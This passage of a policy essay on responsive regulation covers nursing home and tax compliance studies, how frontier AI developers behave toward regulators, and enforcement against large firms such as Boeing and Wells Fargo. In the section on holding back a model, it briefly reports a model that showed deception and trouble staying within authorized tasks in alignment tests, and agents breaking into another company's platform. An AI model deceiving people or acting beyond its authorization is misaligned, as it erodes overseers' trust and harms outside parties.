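The Australian nursing home research did follow firms over time. In 1987 the federal government took over inspections and introduced 31 standards for results such as residents' health, privacy and safety. A team of at least two inspectors spent an average of 6.5 hours in each home, rated it on every standard, and then discussed the ratings with the staff. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, report that teams inspected 410 homes and returned to 341 of them, mostly 18 to 20 months later. The researchers measured compliance by the number of standards a home met in the official ratings, from 0 to 31, so they didn't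 have to rely on the manager's own account.

These scores were unusually reliable. When independent inspectors rated 50 of the homes, the correlations ranged from 0.93 to 0.96. The Dutch inspectors differed over how to respond to a violation, which is a separate question from whether one exists. An agency could therefore train its inspectors to reach the same findings, and they might still treat firms very differently.

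*Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994) compared nursing home inspection teams with different attitudes toward homes that broke the rules. Some teams believed in reintegrative shaming, which means condemning the violation while continuing to accept the manager. Others were tolerant and understanding, and others stigmatized the violators. Compliance improved significantly after visits from reintegrative teams and fell by about as much after visits from stigmatizing teams. Homes visited by tolerant teams came in between. So inspectors seem to do best when they make their disapproval clear and remain respectful. But reintegrative shaming had no effect where the home and the team had no link.

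According to Mascini and van Wijk, Ekaterina Botchkovar and Charles Tittle argued in 2005 that the nursing home test had essential flaws. In their own test with Russian respondents, neither kind of shaming reduced rule-breaking.

The 1996 study tested whether managers who thought the process was fair went on to comply better. Only one of six aspects of fairness predicted improvement: the manager's sense of having had some control over the process, for example by getting a chance to put the home's case. Even this could be luck, because six independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold have a 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent, chance of producing at least one false positive. Fairness was more clearly connected with managers' satisfaction. The managers accepted an average of 28.5 of the 31 ratings, but 35 percent disagreed that inspection teams were consistent.

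Fear of punishment did not predict compliance well. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai found partial support for the idea that nursing homes complied more when their managers expected inspectors to detect violations. They found no support for the idea that homes complied more when managers expected sanctions to be certain or severe, although the government could cut off a home's funding and a state could withdraw its license. This counts against the claim that severe sanctions at the top of the pyramid make persuasion work. However, the researchers interviewed directors of nursing, while fines and the loss of a license fell mainly on the owners. A survey of an AI company could have the same problem if it asked the head of safety about a penalty that worried only the chief executive.

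Cause and effect are hard to separate because inspectors were not assigned to homes at random. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite 1994) found that compliance improved more where inspectors trusted the home. But inspectors also acted with more distrust toward homes at risk of slipping into poor care, so they may simply have recognized which homes were about to improve. The comparison of reintegrative and stigmatizing teams is less prone to this problem because it uses a team's general attitude, not its opinion of one home. Braithwaite and colleagues acknowledge that they could not run randomized trials.

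### Research since 2020

*Responsive regulation in practice* (van der Heijden, 2020), the broadest recent assessment, found mixed results. The review began with 1,012 journal articles and found 30 that directly observed how well responsive regulation performed, covering 24 separate cases. Responsive regulation did better than the alternative in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten, the result depended heavily on how officials applied it, how firms experienced it, and what other reforms were under way. Half of the favorable cases had no figures for the improvement. A version of the review appeared in a journal as *Why meta-research matters to regulation and governance scholarship* (van der Heijden, 2021).

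The tally also depends on a loose definition of responsive regulation. One of the successes comes from Jiangsu Province in China, where officials enforced a new energy efficiency rule strictly at first and relaxed once they knew the firms better. Energy savings increased, but the officials reversed the order of the enforcement pyramid, which starts with persuasion and escalates to penalties.

Nobody appears to have repeated the Australian or Dutch surveys of firms since 2020. Newer studies tend to ask the public instead. For example, *The (un)intended effects of street-level bureaucrats' enforcement style* (de Boer, 2021) examines whether an official's style affects citizens' obedience and their willingness to shame the official publicly.

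### An informal request to an AI developer

Suppose an examiner emails a frontier AI developer to ask whether it could repeat a cybersecurity test before releasing a model. The examiner means this as a suggestion. The company's lawyers know that the agency can halt the release, so they treat the email as the first step toward an order. They tell the engineers to stop talking to the examiner, and they take two weeks to approve a guarded reply. The examiner concludes that the company is stalling and escalates.

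To avoid this, officials could state in the email whether the law requires the test, whether the company may decline, and whether the agency could use the answer as evidence. That seems to conflict with minimal sufficiency, which suggests that officials should avoid mentioning threats. Van der Heijden recommends explaining the strategy to firms at the start of the relationship. An AI regulator could publish its pyramid once, in general terms, and not repeat it in routine messages. The Dutch visits also suggest that because a single warning can undo the benefit of an hour of help, officials should give advice and warnings in separate meetings.

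The nursing home results support showing a developer the draft findings and considering its reply before making them final. This takes little effort, and resentment can do harm even when a company pays its fine. The director of an American nursing home association told the researchers that owners who thought a fine was unfair would take the money from residents' food. A resentful AI developer might take the money for a fine from its safety budget.

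Inconsistent enforcement is more serious in a small industry because every firm will find out about it. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, surveyed 233 American firms about a severe penalty against another company in their industry. Only 42 percent could identify the case, although 89 percent could name some enforcement action against another firm. There are fewer than ten major AI developers, so all of them would probably hear of a penalty within days, and their lawyers would compare it with how the regulator had treated their own clients.

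Assigning each company a permanent team of examiners could make this worse. The teams may develop different habits, as the Dutch ones did, and a developer with a lenient team could release its models sooner. The regulator could check for differences before the examiners start work by giving them all the same invented cases and comparing their answers. Later, examiners assigned to another company could review each proposed escalation. Van der Heijden cites evidence that this kind of peer review makes enforcement less arbitrary. If a developer suspected favoritism, the regulator could also point to the review instead of relying on one examiner's word.

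## How frontier AI developers behave toward regulators

To avoid misreading an AI company, examiners need a way to describe its attitude toward them separately from whether it has broken a rule. Valerie Braithwaite, an Australian psychologist, developed one through research on nursing homes and taxpayers. She distinguishes five motivational postures, which are stances a person can take toward an authority.

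### Five postures

Four of the postures came from the Australian nursing home project. As Valerie Braithwaite (2009) recounts in *Defiance in Taxation and Governance*, the researchers began by testing an older classification by Robert Kagan and John Scholz. That scheme prescribes penalties for companies that break the law because it pays, persuasion for those that object to a rule on principle, and advice for those that are badly organized. The inspectors instead ranked homes on a single scale from bad apples to good ones, and didn't separate greedy managers from incompetent ones.

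The managers cared mostly about their relationship with the inspectors and about keeping their dignity after a bad report. The researchers gave up looking for "true" motives and studied these reactions instead. They asked directors of nursing what they thought of the inspection and what goals they and the inspectors had. Using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups answers that tend to go together, they identified four postures. The fifth, game-playing, came from later work on taxpayers, because tax law is unclear enough to reward looking for loopholes.

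| Posture | Attitude toward the regulator | Response it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Believes in the purpose of the rules and builds them into everyday management | Expert advice and argument, and recognition for exceeding the standard |
| Capitulation | Does as told to stay out of trouble, without thinking much about the purpose | Clear instructions and approval |
| Resistance | Thinks the regulator is unfair or oppressive and wants it to change | A fair hearing, then incentives to comply |
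| Disengagement | Doesn't care what the regulator thinks or does | Close monitoring with credible sanctions, or making the violation impossible |
| Game-playing | Obeys the letter of the law while defeating its purpose | Agreement on what the law is for, and broad principles that are harder to evade |

People who resist a regulator still accept its authority over them, and it may learn from their complaints what to fix. Because disengaged people and game-players don't accept that authority, Braithwaite and Job's *The Theoretical Base for the ATO Compliance Model* treats those two postures as a separate dimension called dissociation.

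Posture and compliance can differ. A manager who resents every rule may still obey because refusing is too much trouble, and a disaster can still happen under a committed manager. In the nursing home data, commitment and capitulation were associated with better compliance, and resistance and disengagement with worse compliance. Disengaged homes got worse whatever the inspectors did. Resistant homes improved if their managers found the inspectors cooperative and the inspectors decided not to intervene. Valerie Braithwaite concludes that the opposite of tit-for-tat can sometimes work. But here too, inspectors may have recognized which homes were about to improve.

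The link between posture and compliance can also be weak. Hauptman, Žmuk and Dečman (2024), in *Tax governance in compliance*, found a correlation of −0.149 between defiance and voluntary tax compliance, so defiance accounted for about 2 percent of the variation. Officials can probably learn more from a person's posture about how to approach them than about whether they are breaking the law.

People also hold more than one posture. In the nursing homes, a manager's resistance could rise after an unpleasant inspection while commitment stayed the same. *Motivations for Tax Compliance* (Tan and Braithwaite, 2018) found that small business owners in New Zealand sometimes cooperated with the tax authority and sometimes defied it, depending on the circumstances.

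### The tax office's compliance model

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) built the postures into an enforcement pyramid. A task force on the cash economy developed this compliance model between 1996 and 1998, when the government was planning a new goods-and-services tax and needed the public to cooperate. Valerie Braithwaite (2007) reports in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* that tax authorities in Britain, New Zealand, Indonesia, Timor-Leste and Pennsylvania later adapted it.

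A training diagram matched each posture with a type of enforcement. Committed taxpayers, at the base of the diagram, got education and help with their records. Officials reviewed capitulating taxpayers' records in person, audited resistant taxpayers, with or without a penalty, and prosecuted disengaged ones. The ATO told staff to escalate in steps and follow fair procedures throughout, so they were not supposed to take taxpayers straight to court for a dismissive tone. Staff also looked for the cause of a violation, such as ignorance or financial hardship.

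The diagram fits some of the evidence better than the rest. It puts resistance near the top, although resistant nursing homes did best with helpful inspectors. It also leaves out game-players, who can afford good lawyers and may stay within the law at every step.

When the new tax arrived in 2000, the Australian Taxation Office spent two years offering advisory visits and helplines, and penalized only deliberate avoidance. It then increased audits. Valerie Braithwaite suggests that some taxpayers thought the office had become lenient during those two years.

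The current version, in the ATO's *How we help and influence taxpayers*, replaces the five postures with four groups: people willing to do the right thing, people who try but don't always succeed, people who don't want to comply, and people who have decided not to comply. These groups are probably easier for staff to apply, but they mix ability with attitude and no longer separate a taxpayer who objects to a rule from one who exploits it. An AI regulator would need that distinction. A developer might train a model with slightly less than 10^26 operations to avoid a legal threshold, which would be game-playing, or only because a smaller model was cheaper.

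### From people to companies

Valerie Braithwaite's postures describe how people protect their sense of self-worth, which a company doesn't have. She contrasts her approach with that of Christine Oliver, who in 1991 classified how organizations deal with outside pressure. They may go along with it, compromise, avoid it, manipulate its source or openly defy it. Oliver treats these as tactics an organization chooses to serve its interests. Frontier developers employ lobbyists and communications staff to choose such tactics, so Oliver's account may fit a company's public statements better than Braithwaite's does.

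Postures are more useful for describing the people inside the company. Gray and Silbey, in *Governing Inside the Organization*, observed safety practices at several sites and found that people in different positions saw the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending partly on their expertise and autonomy. At an AI developer, a safety researcher might welcome an examiner who can insist on a test that the product team wants to skip, while the product team might see the examiner as a delay.

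Below, a whole company's "posture" is shorthand for a pattern in what the company has said and done.

### The European code

The clearest comparison of how developers behave toward regulators comes from their responses to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI.

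Companies may have signed the code out of commitment or for its practical advantages. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, so a company that cared only about money might well have signed. Google signed while warning that the act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe, which is closer to capitulation with some resistance than to commitment. In July 2026, OpenAI explained how its practices matched the code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026), which appeared two days before the EU gained the power to enforce these rules. A company might explain itself at that point because it is committed and wants to help its regulator, or merely because it wants to avoid becoming the first target.

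Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In a statement quoted in Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*, xAI said it supported AI safety but called other parts of the act and code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an "over-reach". At least on paper, this shows commitment to the safety rules and resistance to others. xAI could also be seeking credit for safety while avoiding the chapters that would cost it more.

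Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, arguing that it restricted innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path. This is resistance rather than disengagement, because Meta gave reasons and tried to change the regulator's course. Refusing was also legal, so a regulator that treated it as a violation would be punishing Meta for disagreeing. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, though The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* notes that they lose the legal certainty the code gives signatories.

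The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed the code either, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This might reflect disengagement, or Europe might matter little to their business. When a developer refuses without explaining why in public, an official has very little evidence for judging its motives.

### State and federal bills

American developers have taken more varied positions at home. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, though it said it would prefer a federal law. A month earlier, OpenAI had written to California's governor asking the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have spared companies from proving the same thing twice, but it would also have let them meet a legal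 duty in California by signing a voluntary code. Whether that counts as game-playing depends on whether the code demanded at least as much as the California duty.

When New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for it. In June of that year, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had criticized an earlier version as too broad. Anthropic may have changed its position because the legislature fixed the problem, or because it could no longer stop the law.

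ARI reports that three states now have laws requiring safety frameworks, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a plan for federal legislation. Publishing a plan shows that a company is not disengaged, but it takes little effort, and a company that expects regulation has an interest in writing the first draft of the law.

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had written and been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required outside evaluators to hold a license, would have let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court, and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the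 bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

A company that simply wanted to be left alone would hardly propose letting the government block its models. But the bill would make that power hard to use, because officials would have to persuade a judge before the halt, when they might have only a test result and a worrying probability. ARI's emergency order would not require a judge's approval first. The draft would also have weakened some protections in the states, where Anthropic had won credit for supporting regulation. The revised text will be better evidence than the apology because it will show how much state law the company wanted to keep.

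Large developers also have a federal arrangement that involves no regulator. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reported that leading AI and technology firms had signed a "morally binding" agreement in September. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasted the agreement with Europe's rules. A court could not enforce the agreement, so signing it is hardly evidence of any posture toward regulators.

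### Holding back a model

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a more expensive step than signing a statement. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

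This is some of the best public evidence of commitment from any developer. Still, a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI had another reason to be cautious after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The delay may also have been short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. ARI writes that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models. Nothing suggests that the administration did so here, but a company facing that possibility might prefer to withdraw a model before officials ask.

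OpenAI was also following a standard it had set itself, and ARI points out that developers can change such standards whenever they like. A company can take safety seriously and still resent outsiders having a say. An examiner at such a company would meet careful engineers and hostile lawyers, and both would accurately reflect the company's attitudes.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that they suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

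Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The measure would also push developers toward reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, because that can make a model more capable without much improving its perplexity.

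Altman and Brockman's proposal would bind OpenAI too, which counts in its favor, but a limit based on a poor measure could look strict and constrain nobody. Kaplan's reply is also ambiguous, since a rival might raise technical objections either to fix a limit or to avoid one. A regulator can partly settle this without guessing at motives by testing whether models with similar perplexity differ greatly in dangerous abilities, then asking both companies to accept a better measure. A company that keeps objecting to every measure and never proposes one is probably stalling.

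### Money in the midterms

Developers and their executives also tried to influence who would write the laws. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own group for state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

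*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the industry's groups did poorly in the November 2026 elections and the pro-safety groups did well, but that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so a group's record may depend more on which party's candidates it backed than on how much it spent.

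Campaign spending is a poor measure of posture on its own. Anthropic's donation is consistent with commitment, but it could also serve the company's interests, since rules that Anthropic already follows would burden a careless competitor more. Brockman gave his own money rather than OpenAI's, but a regulator would be unwise to ignore it. Within about a year, OpenAI supported the RAISE Act, Brockman, its president, helped pay for a campaign against the act's sponsor, and its safety team stopped a major release. Brockman then signed a proposal for limits on the whole industry.

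These facts need not reflect a single underlying attitude. Brockman may sincerely both oppose state laws and want an agreement among developers. An examiner who labeled OpenAI "resistant" because of the campaign money might alienate the safety staff who most wanted to help. Labeling it "committed" because of the shelved model might lead the examiner to miss an effort to weaken the law the examination is based on.

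### Telling strategy from motive

Public statements mostly reveal a company's strategy rather than its motives. A calculating developer would sign the code, publish a plan and speak warmly about safety, just as a committed one would. Valerie Braithwaite never claimed that postures were pure motives, but her respondents had less reason to perform for an audience than a company issuing a press release.

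A regulator doesn't always need to know why a firm complies, because a calculating firm also complies unless cheating becomes very profitable or hard to detect. To judge a firm's motive, the regulator should look for evidence of how it behaves in those situations.

Suppose an examiner thinks a developer is equally likely to be committed or calculating. If 95 percent of committed developers and 80 percent of calculating ones would sign a voluntary code, a signature raises the chance that the developer is committed from 50 to only 54 percent. Now suppose the developer instead reports a failed safety test that nobody outside the company could have discovered. If 60 percent of committed developers and 5 percent of calculating ones would do this, the chance rises from 50 to 92 percent.

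Examiners could compare the tests a developer runs on models it plans to release with those it runs on models only its own staff will use. They could check how long a developer knew about an incident before reporting it, and whether it did so before a journalist asked about it. Records of release decisions would show how often safety staff objected, who overruled them and what each delay cost. A regulator could also ask for the draft laws and amendments that a developer sends to legislators and compare them with its public statements. The public saw this last kind of evidence about Anthropic only because of a leak.

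European officials have begun to collect some of this. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Complete answers that include embarrassing details would be better evidence of commitment than signing the code. But companies will learn what officials look for, and a calculating developer might volunteer a few small failures to build trust before hiding a large one. Examiners would therefore need to verify some of the records themselves.

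Regulators should also be open about what they are checking. Vivienne Waller studied Australian Taxation Office (ATO) officials who visited used-car dealers, supposedly to confirm their business registrations. The dealers didn't believe this, because the government already had the information, and the officials themselves weren't sure whether to look for signs of tax evasion. When the ATO acted on suspicions from the visits, it undermined the cooperative relationship the visits were meant to build. An AI examiner who used a friendly technical meeting to gather evidence about a company's motives would risk the same result.

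## What happened when regulators faced very large firms

An examiner who concludes that a developer is stalling needs a sanction the agency is willing to use. Ayres and Braithwaite conceded in 1992 that some sanctions are too drastic to use, and closing a firm becomes more drastic as more people depend on it. The cases of Australia's big banks, Boeing, Arthur Andersen and Wells Fargo show how far regulators and prosecutors went against large firms that many people depended on.

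### Australia's big banks

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) polices how banks, insurers and financial advisers treat their customers. In 2018 Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge, led a royal commission (a public inquiry that can compel evidence) that examined ASIC's record.

One of the scandals was that firms had charged customers for financial advice nobody gave them. According to the chronology in *Final Report* (Hayne, 2019), ASIC announced in April 2015 that it was investigating these fees. In April 2018, a few days before the commission's first hearings on the subject, ASIC accepted enforceable undertakings (negotiated promises that a court can enforce) from two of the largest banks, ANZ and Commonwealth Bank. It first sued for civil penalties over the fees in September 2018, more than three years after announcing the investigation. Some firms may have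 kept charging the fees until the hearings exposed them.

When ASIC did impose penalties, they were often tiny. The insurer AAI paid A$43,200 over advertising that ASIC considered misleading, about 0.01 percent of the A$426 million in premiums it collected from those policies that year. AAI never accepted that the advertising was misleading, and one of its executives told the commission that the general view had been to pay and move on.

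ifa's *ASIC* (2018), a hostile opinion article in the trade press, repeats some figures from Hayne's interim report. Over ten years, ASIC's infringement notices to the major banks came to less than A$1.3 million, while Commonwealth Bank alone made A$9.93 billion in a single year. Only ten of the 1,102 proceedings ASIC started in about the same period were against major banks. That count proves less than it seems to, because there are only four major banks and ten cases against four companies is a high rate. The size of the penalties is harder to excuse.

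ASIC could move much faster against a small firm. On March 22, 2018, it raised concerns with Dover Financial Advisers about a policy that tried to make clients bear the losses from bad advice. In May it told Dover that it would hold a hearing on whether the firm could keep operating. Dover agreed to close by July 6 and give up its license, according to ASIC's *Dover Financial Advisers’ financial services licence to be cancelled* (2018). This outcome was also negotiated, but ASIC could plausibly have shut Dover down.

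Hayne blamed ASIC's culture. He thought ASIC started by asking "How can this be resolved by agreement?" when it should have asked "Why not litigate?" He did not reject the enforcement pyramid, which ASIC's written policies already followed. He thought it plainly called for the most severe responses when large firms seriously broke the law. He also wanted ASIC to keep enforcement staff out of routine dealings with firms, because supervisors might explain away bad conduct by companies they knew well.

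The law was also partly to blame. Hughes (2019), in *ASIC's approach to enforcement after the Royal Commission*, pointed out that breaching the basic duties of a financial services licensee carried no penalty until March 2019. ASIC could respond to those breaches by negotiating or by acting against the license, with little in between. That is a broken pyramid in Scott's sense, and it works worst on firms whose licenses the regulator would not dare to cancel. But many other provisions did carry penalties, and Hayne found that ASIC could have taken much stronger steps.

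Parliament then raised the maximum civil penalty for a company to A$525 million. ASIC investigated the six largest financial firms more often but soon lost two prominent court cases, one by a single vote in the High Court. In 2021 its new chair, Joe Longo, stopped emphasizing the "why not litigate" slogan but promised to keep litigating (Goh, 2021, *Litigation still on the cards for ASIC*). ASIC won its largest combined penalties against one company in December 2025, when a court ordered ANZ to pay A$250 million for misconduct that affected the government and at least 65,000 customers, according to ASIC's *Federal Court orders $250 million combined penalties against ANZ* (2025).

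Large fines had therefore become usable, but it is less clear whether they work. By September 2025, ASIC had acted against ANZ eleven times in just over a decade (ASIC 2025), and the bank had kept its license throughout. The earlier actions evidently had not reformed it, though most of them came before the biggest penalties.

### Boeing's planes and Boeing's prosecution

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes some Boeing employees to do part of its certification work by checking the company's designs, an arrangement close to enforced self-regulation. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, several of these representatives failed to give the FAA information that could have made the plane safer, according to Business Jet Traveler's account of a congressional investigation. One raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not report them to the FAA. AI developers' employees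 would be in the same position if a regulator relied on them to certify their employer's models.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Pilots were unfamiliar with changes Boeing had made to the flight-control software. Congressional investigators blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and secrecy, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

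The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and others had already done so. The grounding lasted about twenty months. It was a very severe sanction, but it applied to only one model of aircraft. Boeing kept its certificate to manufacture planes and continued to build other models.

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The FAA grounded 171 planes for inspection. Nineteen days after the accident, the agency announced that it would not let Boeing expand MAX production (FAA, 2024). Boeing had been trying to stabilize output at 38 planes a month and had told suppliers that it would soon speed up, according to Air Freight News. The limit of 38 a month therefore blocked the planned increase without requiring Boeing to cut production.

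For much of 2024, the FAA's production limit made no difference. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (2025) reported that investigations and a strike of almost eight weeks pushed output well below it. The limit mattered more once Boeing was ready to build more planes. In October 2025 the FAA allowed 42 a month, after what Yamat and Funk (2025) described as extensive reviews of the production lines. AirInsight's *737 MAX* reports that the agency replaced the fixed limit in March 2026 with oversight based on Boeing's performance. After consulting the FAA, Boeing announced in May that it would increase production to 47 a month, according to the Miami Herald's *Boeing raises 737 production to 47 per month after FAA consultation*. The FAA had also sent more inspectors, so nobody can say how much of any improvement came from the limit.

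Prosecutors were less successful. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about the software. The same day, it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government agrees to drop a charge if the company keeps its promises for a set period. Boeing admitted responsibility. The door plug blew off two days before the three-year agreement was due to end. In May 2024 the department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate fraud prevention program.

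The Justice Department escalated at first, and in July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept probation. A judge rejected the deal that December, partly because it let Boeing veto the government's choice of an independent monitor. In May 2025 the department instead agreed not to prosecute. In return, Boeing committed $1.1 billion, including a fine, money for the victims' families and spending on better compliance. The agreement also let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant.

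The same judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. In his order, *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", since Boeing had signed a confession. He agreed with the families that the deal did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, but the law let him refuse dismissal only if prosecutors had acted in bad faith or given no real reasons. In March 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit rejected the families' petitions in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), holding that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. The families asked the full court to reconsider in April (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

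Boeing broke a deferred prosecution agreement and ended up with a deal that did not even leave a charge pending. The government said that Boeing had made "meaningful progress", which would justify moving back down the pyramid, but the judge was not convinced. The case is consistent with Boeing being too important to convict, especially as a conviction can endanger a company's government contracts, but it does not prove this. The reasons the government gave the court were the benefits of the agreement, the wish for finality and the risk of losing.

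### The conviction of Arthur Andersen

Prosecutors had once taken a major company to trial. Arthur Andersen was one of five accounting firms that audited most large American corporations. In June 2001 it paid $7 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over its audits of Waste Management. That autumn, as the SEC began looking into the energy company Enron, Andersen employees destroyed large numbers of documents about their work for the company.

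The Justice Department indicted Arthur Andersen as a firm in March 2002. Settlement talks failed, and in June a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice. The fine was only $500,000, but SEC rules bar a convicted felon from auditing public companies, and Andersen gave up that work by the end of August. Many clients had left right after the indictment. The firm had employed about 85,000 people worldwide and soon had almost no employees left.

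In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* because the trial judge's instructions had allowed jurors to convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then the firm had collapsed, and the ruling could not bring back its staff and clients the way a court can return a fine with interest.

Andersen's clients needed an auditor, but not Andersen in particular, and most of them moved to the four remaining large firms. This made Andersen's destruction bearable for everyone else, but with only four large firms left, destroying another would be much harder. In 2005 one of the four, KPMG, admitted to selling illegal tax shelters. Prosecutors deferred its prosecution in return for $456 million and an outside monitor. Such agreements became a common way to deal with large companies, including Boeing in 2021.

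Prosecutors may have generalized too far from the Arthur Andersen case. Gabriel Markoff's *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013) examined publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. Andersen was unusually fragile because its business depended on a reputation for honesty and because a conviction automatically took away its right to do its main work. A company that makes planes or AI models might survive a conviction quite well, unless a law imposed a similar ban.

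### Wells Fargo's asset cap

To meet sales targets, employees of Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In September 2016 the authorities fined the bank $185 million. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve went further and barred it from growing beyond the almost $2 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017. The order followed widespread consumer abuses and required the bank to replace three board members, according to ICBA's *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025).

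Wells Fargo's customers could still use their accounts and take out loans, as long as the bank's total assets stayed under the cap. The bank had to improve its governance and risk management and complete an outside review of those changes before the cap could be removed. In June 2025, more than seven years after the order, the Federal Reserve announced that the bank had met these conditions (Federal Reserve, 2025). The rest of the order ended in March 2026, after a second outside review (Federal Reserve, 2026). Wells Fargo then had no public consent orders against it for the first time in at least 15 years (Bloomberg, *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years*, 2026).

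This is the most encouraging of the four histories, but the only measure of success is the Federal Reserve's own judgment. The bank also changed its chief executive and worked through orders from other regulators in those years. It kept getting into trouble, and a 2025 letter from the House Financial Services Committee Democrats lists further penalties, including a $35 million SEC fine for failing to act in the interest of investment clients.

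### Between a fine and closure

A threat to close a firm is credible only if the regulator would rather carry it out than back down. The larger the firm, the more its closure harms people who did nothing wrong, as both the firm and the regulator know. A limit on growth harms these people much less, because it only stops the firm from adding new business.

| Measure | What it stopped | What customers could still get from the firm |
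|---|---|---|
| Andersen's conviction, 2002 | All audits of public companies | Almost nothing |
| Grounding of the 737 MAX, 2019–2020 | Flights of one model | Boeing's other planes |
| Limit on 737 MAX production, 2024 | Growth beyond 38 planes a month | Existing planes, once inspected, and up to 38 new ones a month |
| Wells Fargo's asset cap, 2018–2025 | Growth beyond the bank's 2017 size | Accounts and loans |
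| ANZ's penalties, 2025 | No lawful business | Everything |

Growth limits still cause some harm. Southwest Airlines lowered its forecast of 737 MAX deliveries for 2024, according to the Lincoln Daily News' *FAA halt to Boeing MAX production expansion to hit airlines, suppliers*. But Southwest could keep flying the planes it had.

A growth limit also costs a company more the longer it lasts, even if the regulator takes no further decisions. Suppose a company's revenue would otherwise grow steadily, and a regulator freezes it at its current annual level. The table shows the revenue the company loses as a share of that annual revenue. The last column applies the middle column to a company with revenue of $70 billion a year.

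| Length of freeze | Company growing 5% a year | Company doubling every year | Loss for the doubling company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.02% | 0.25% | $170 million |
| 3 months | 0.15% | 2.3% | $1.6 billion |
| 12 months | 2.5% | 44% | $31 billion |

A twelve-month freeze costs the fast-growing company about 180 times as much as a one-month freeze. This rising cost counters the incentive to stall that Langbein and Kerwin describe. A company can keep its money while it disputes a fine, but under a growth limit it loses more each month until it satisfies the regulator. The pressure is much weaker on a mature company, and it disappears if the company couldn't have grown anyway, as with Boeing in 2024.

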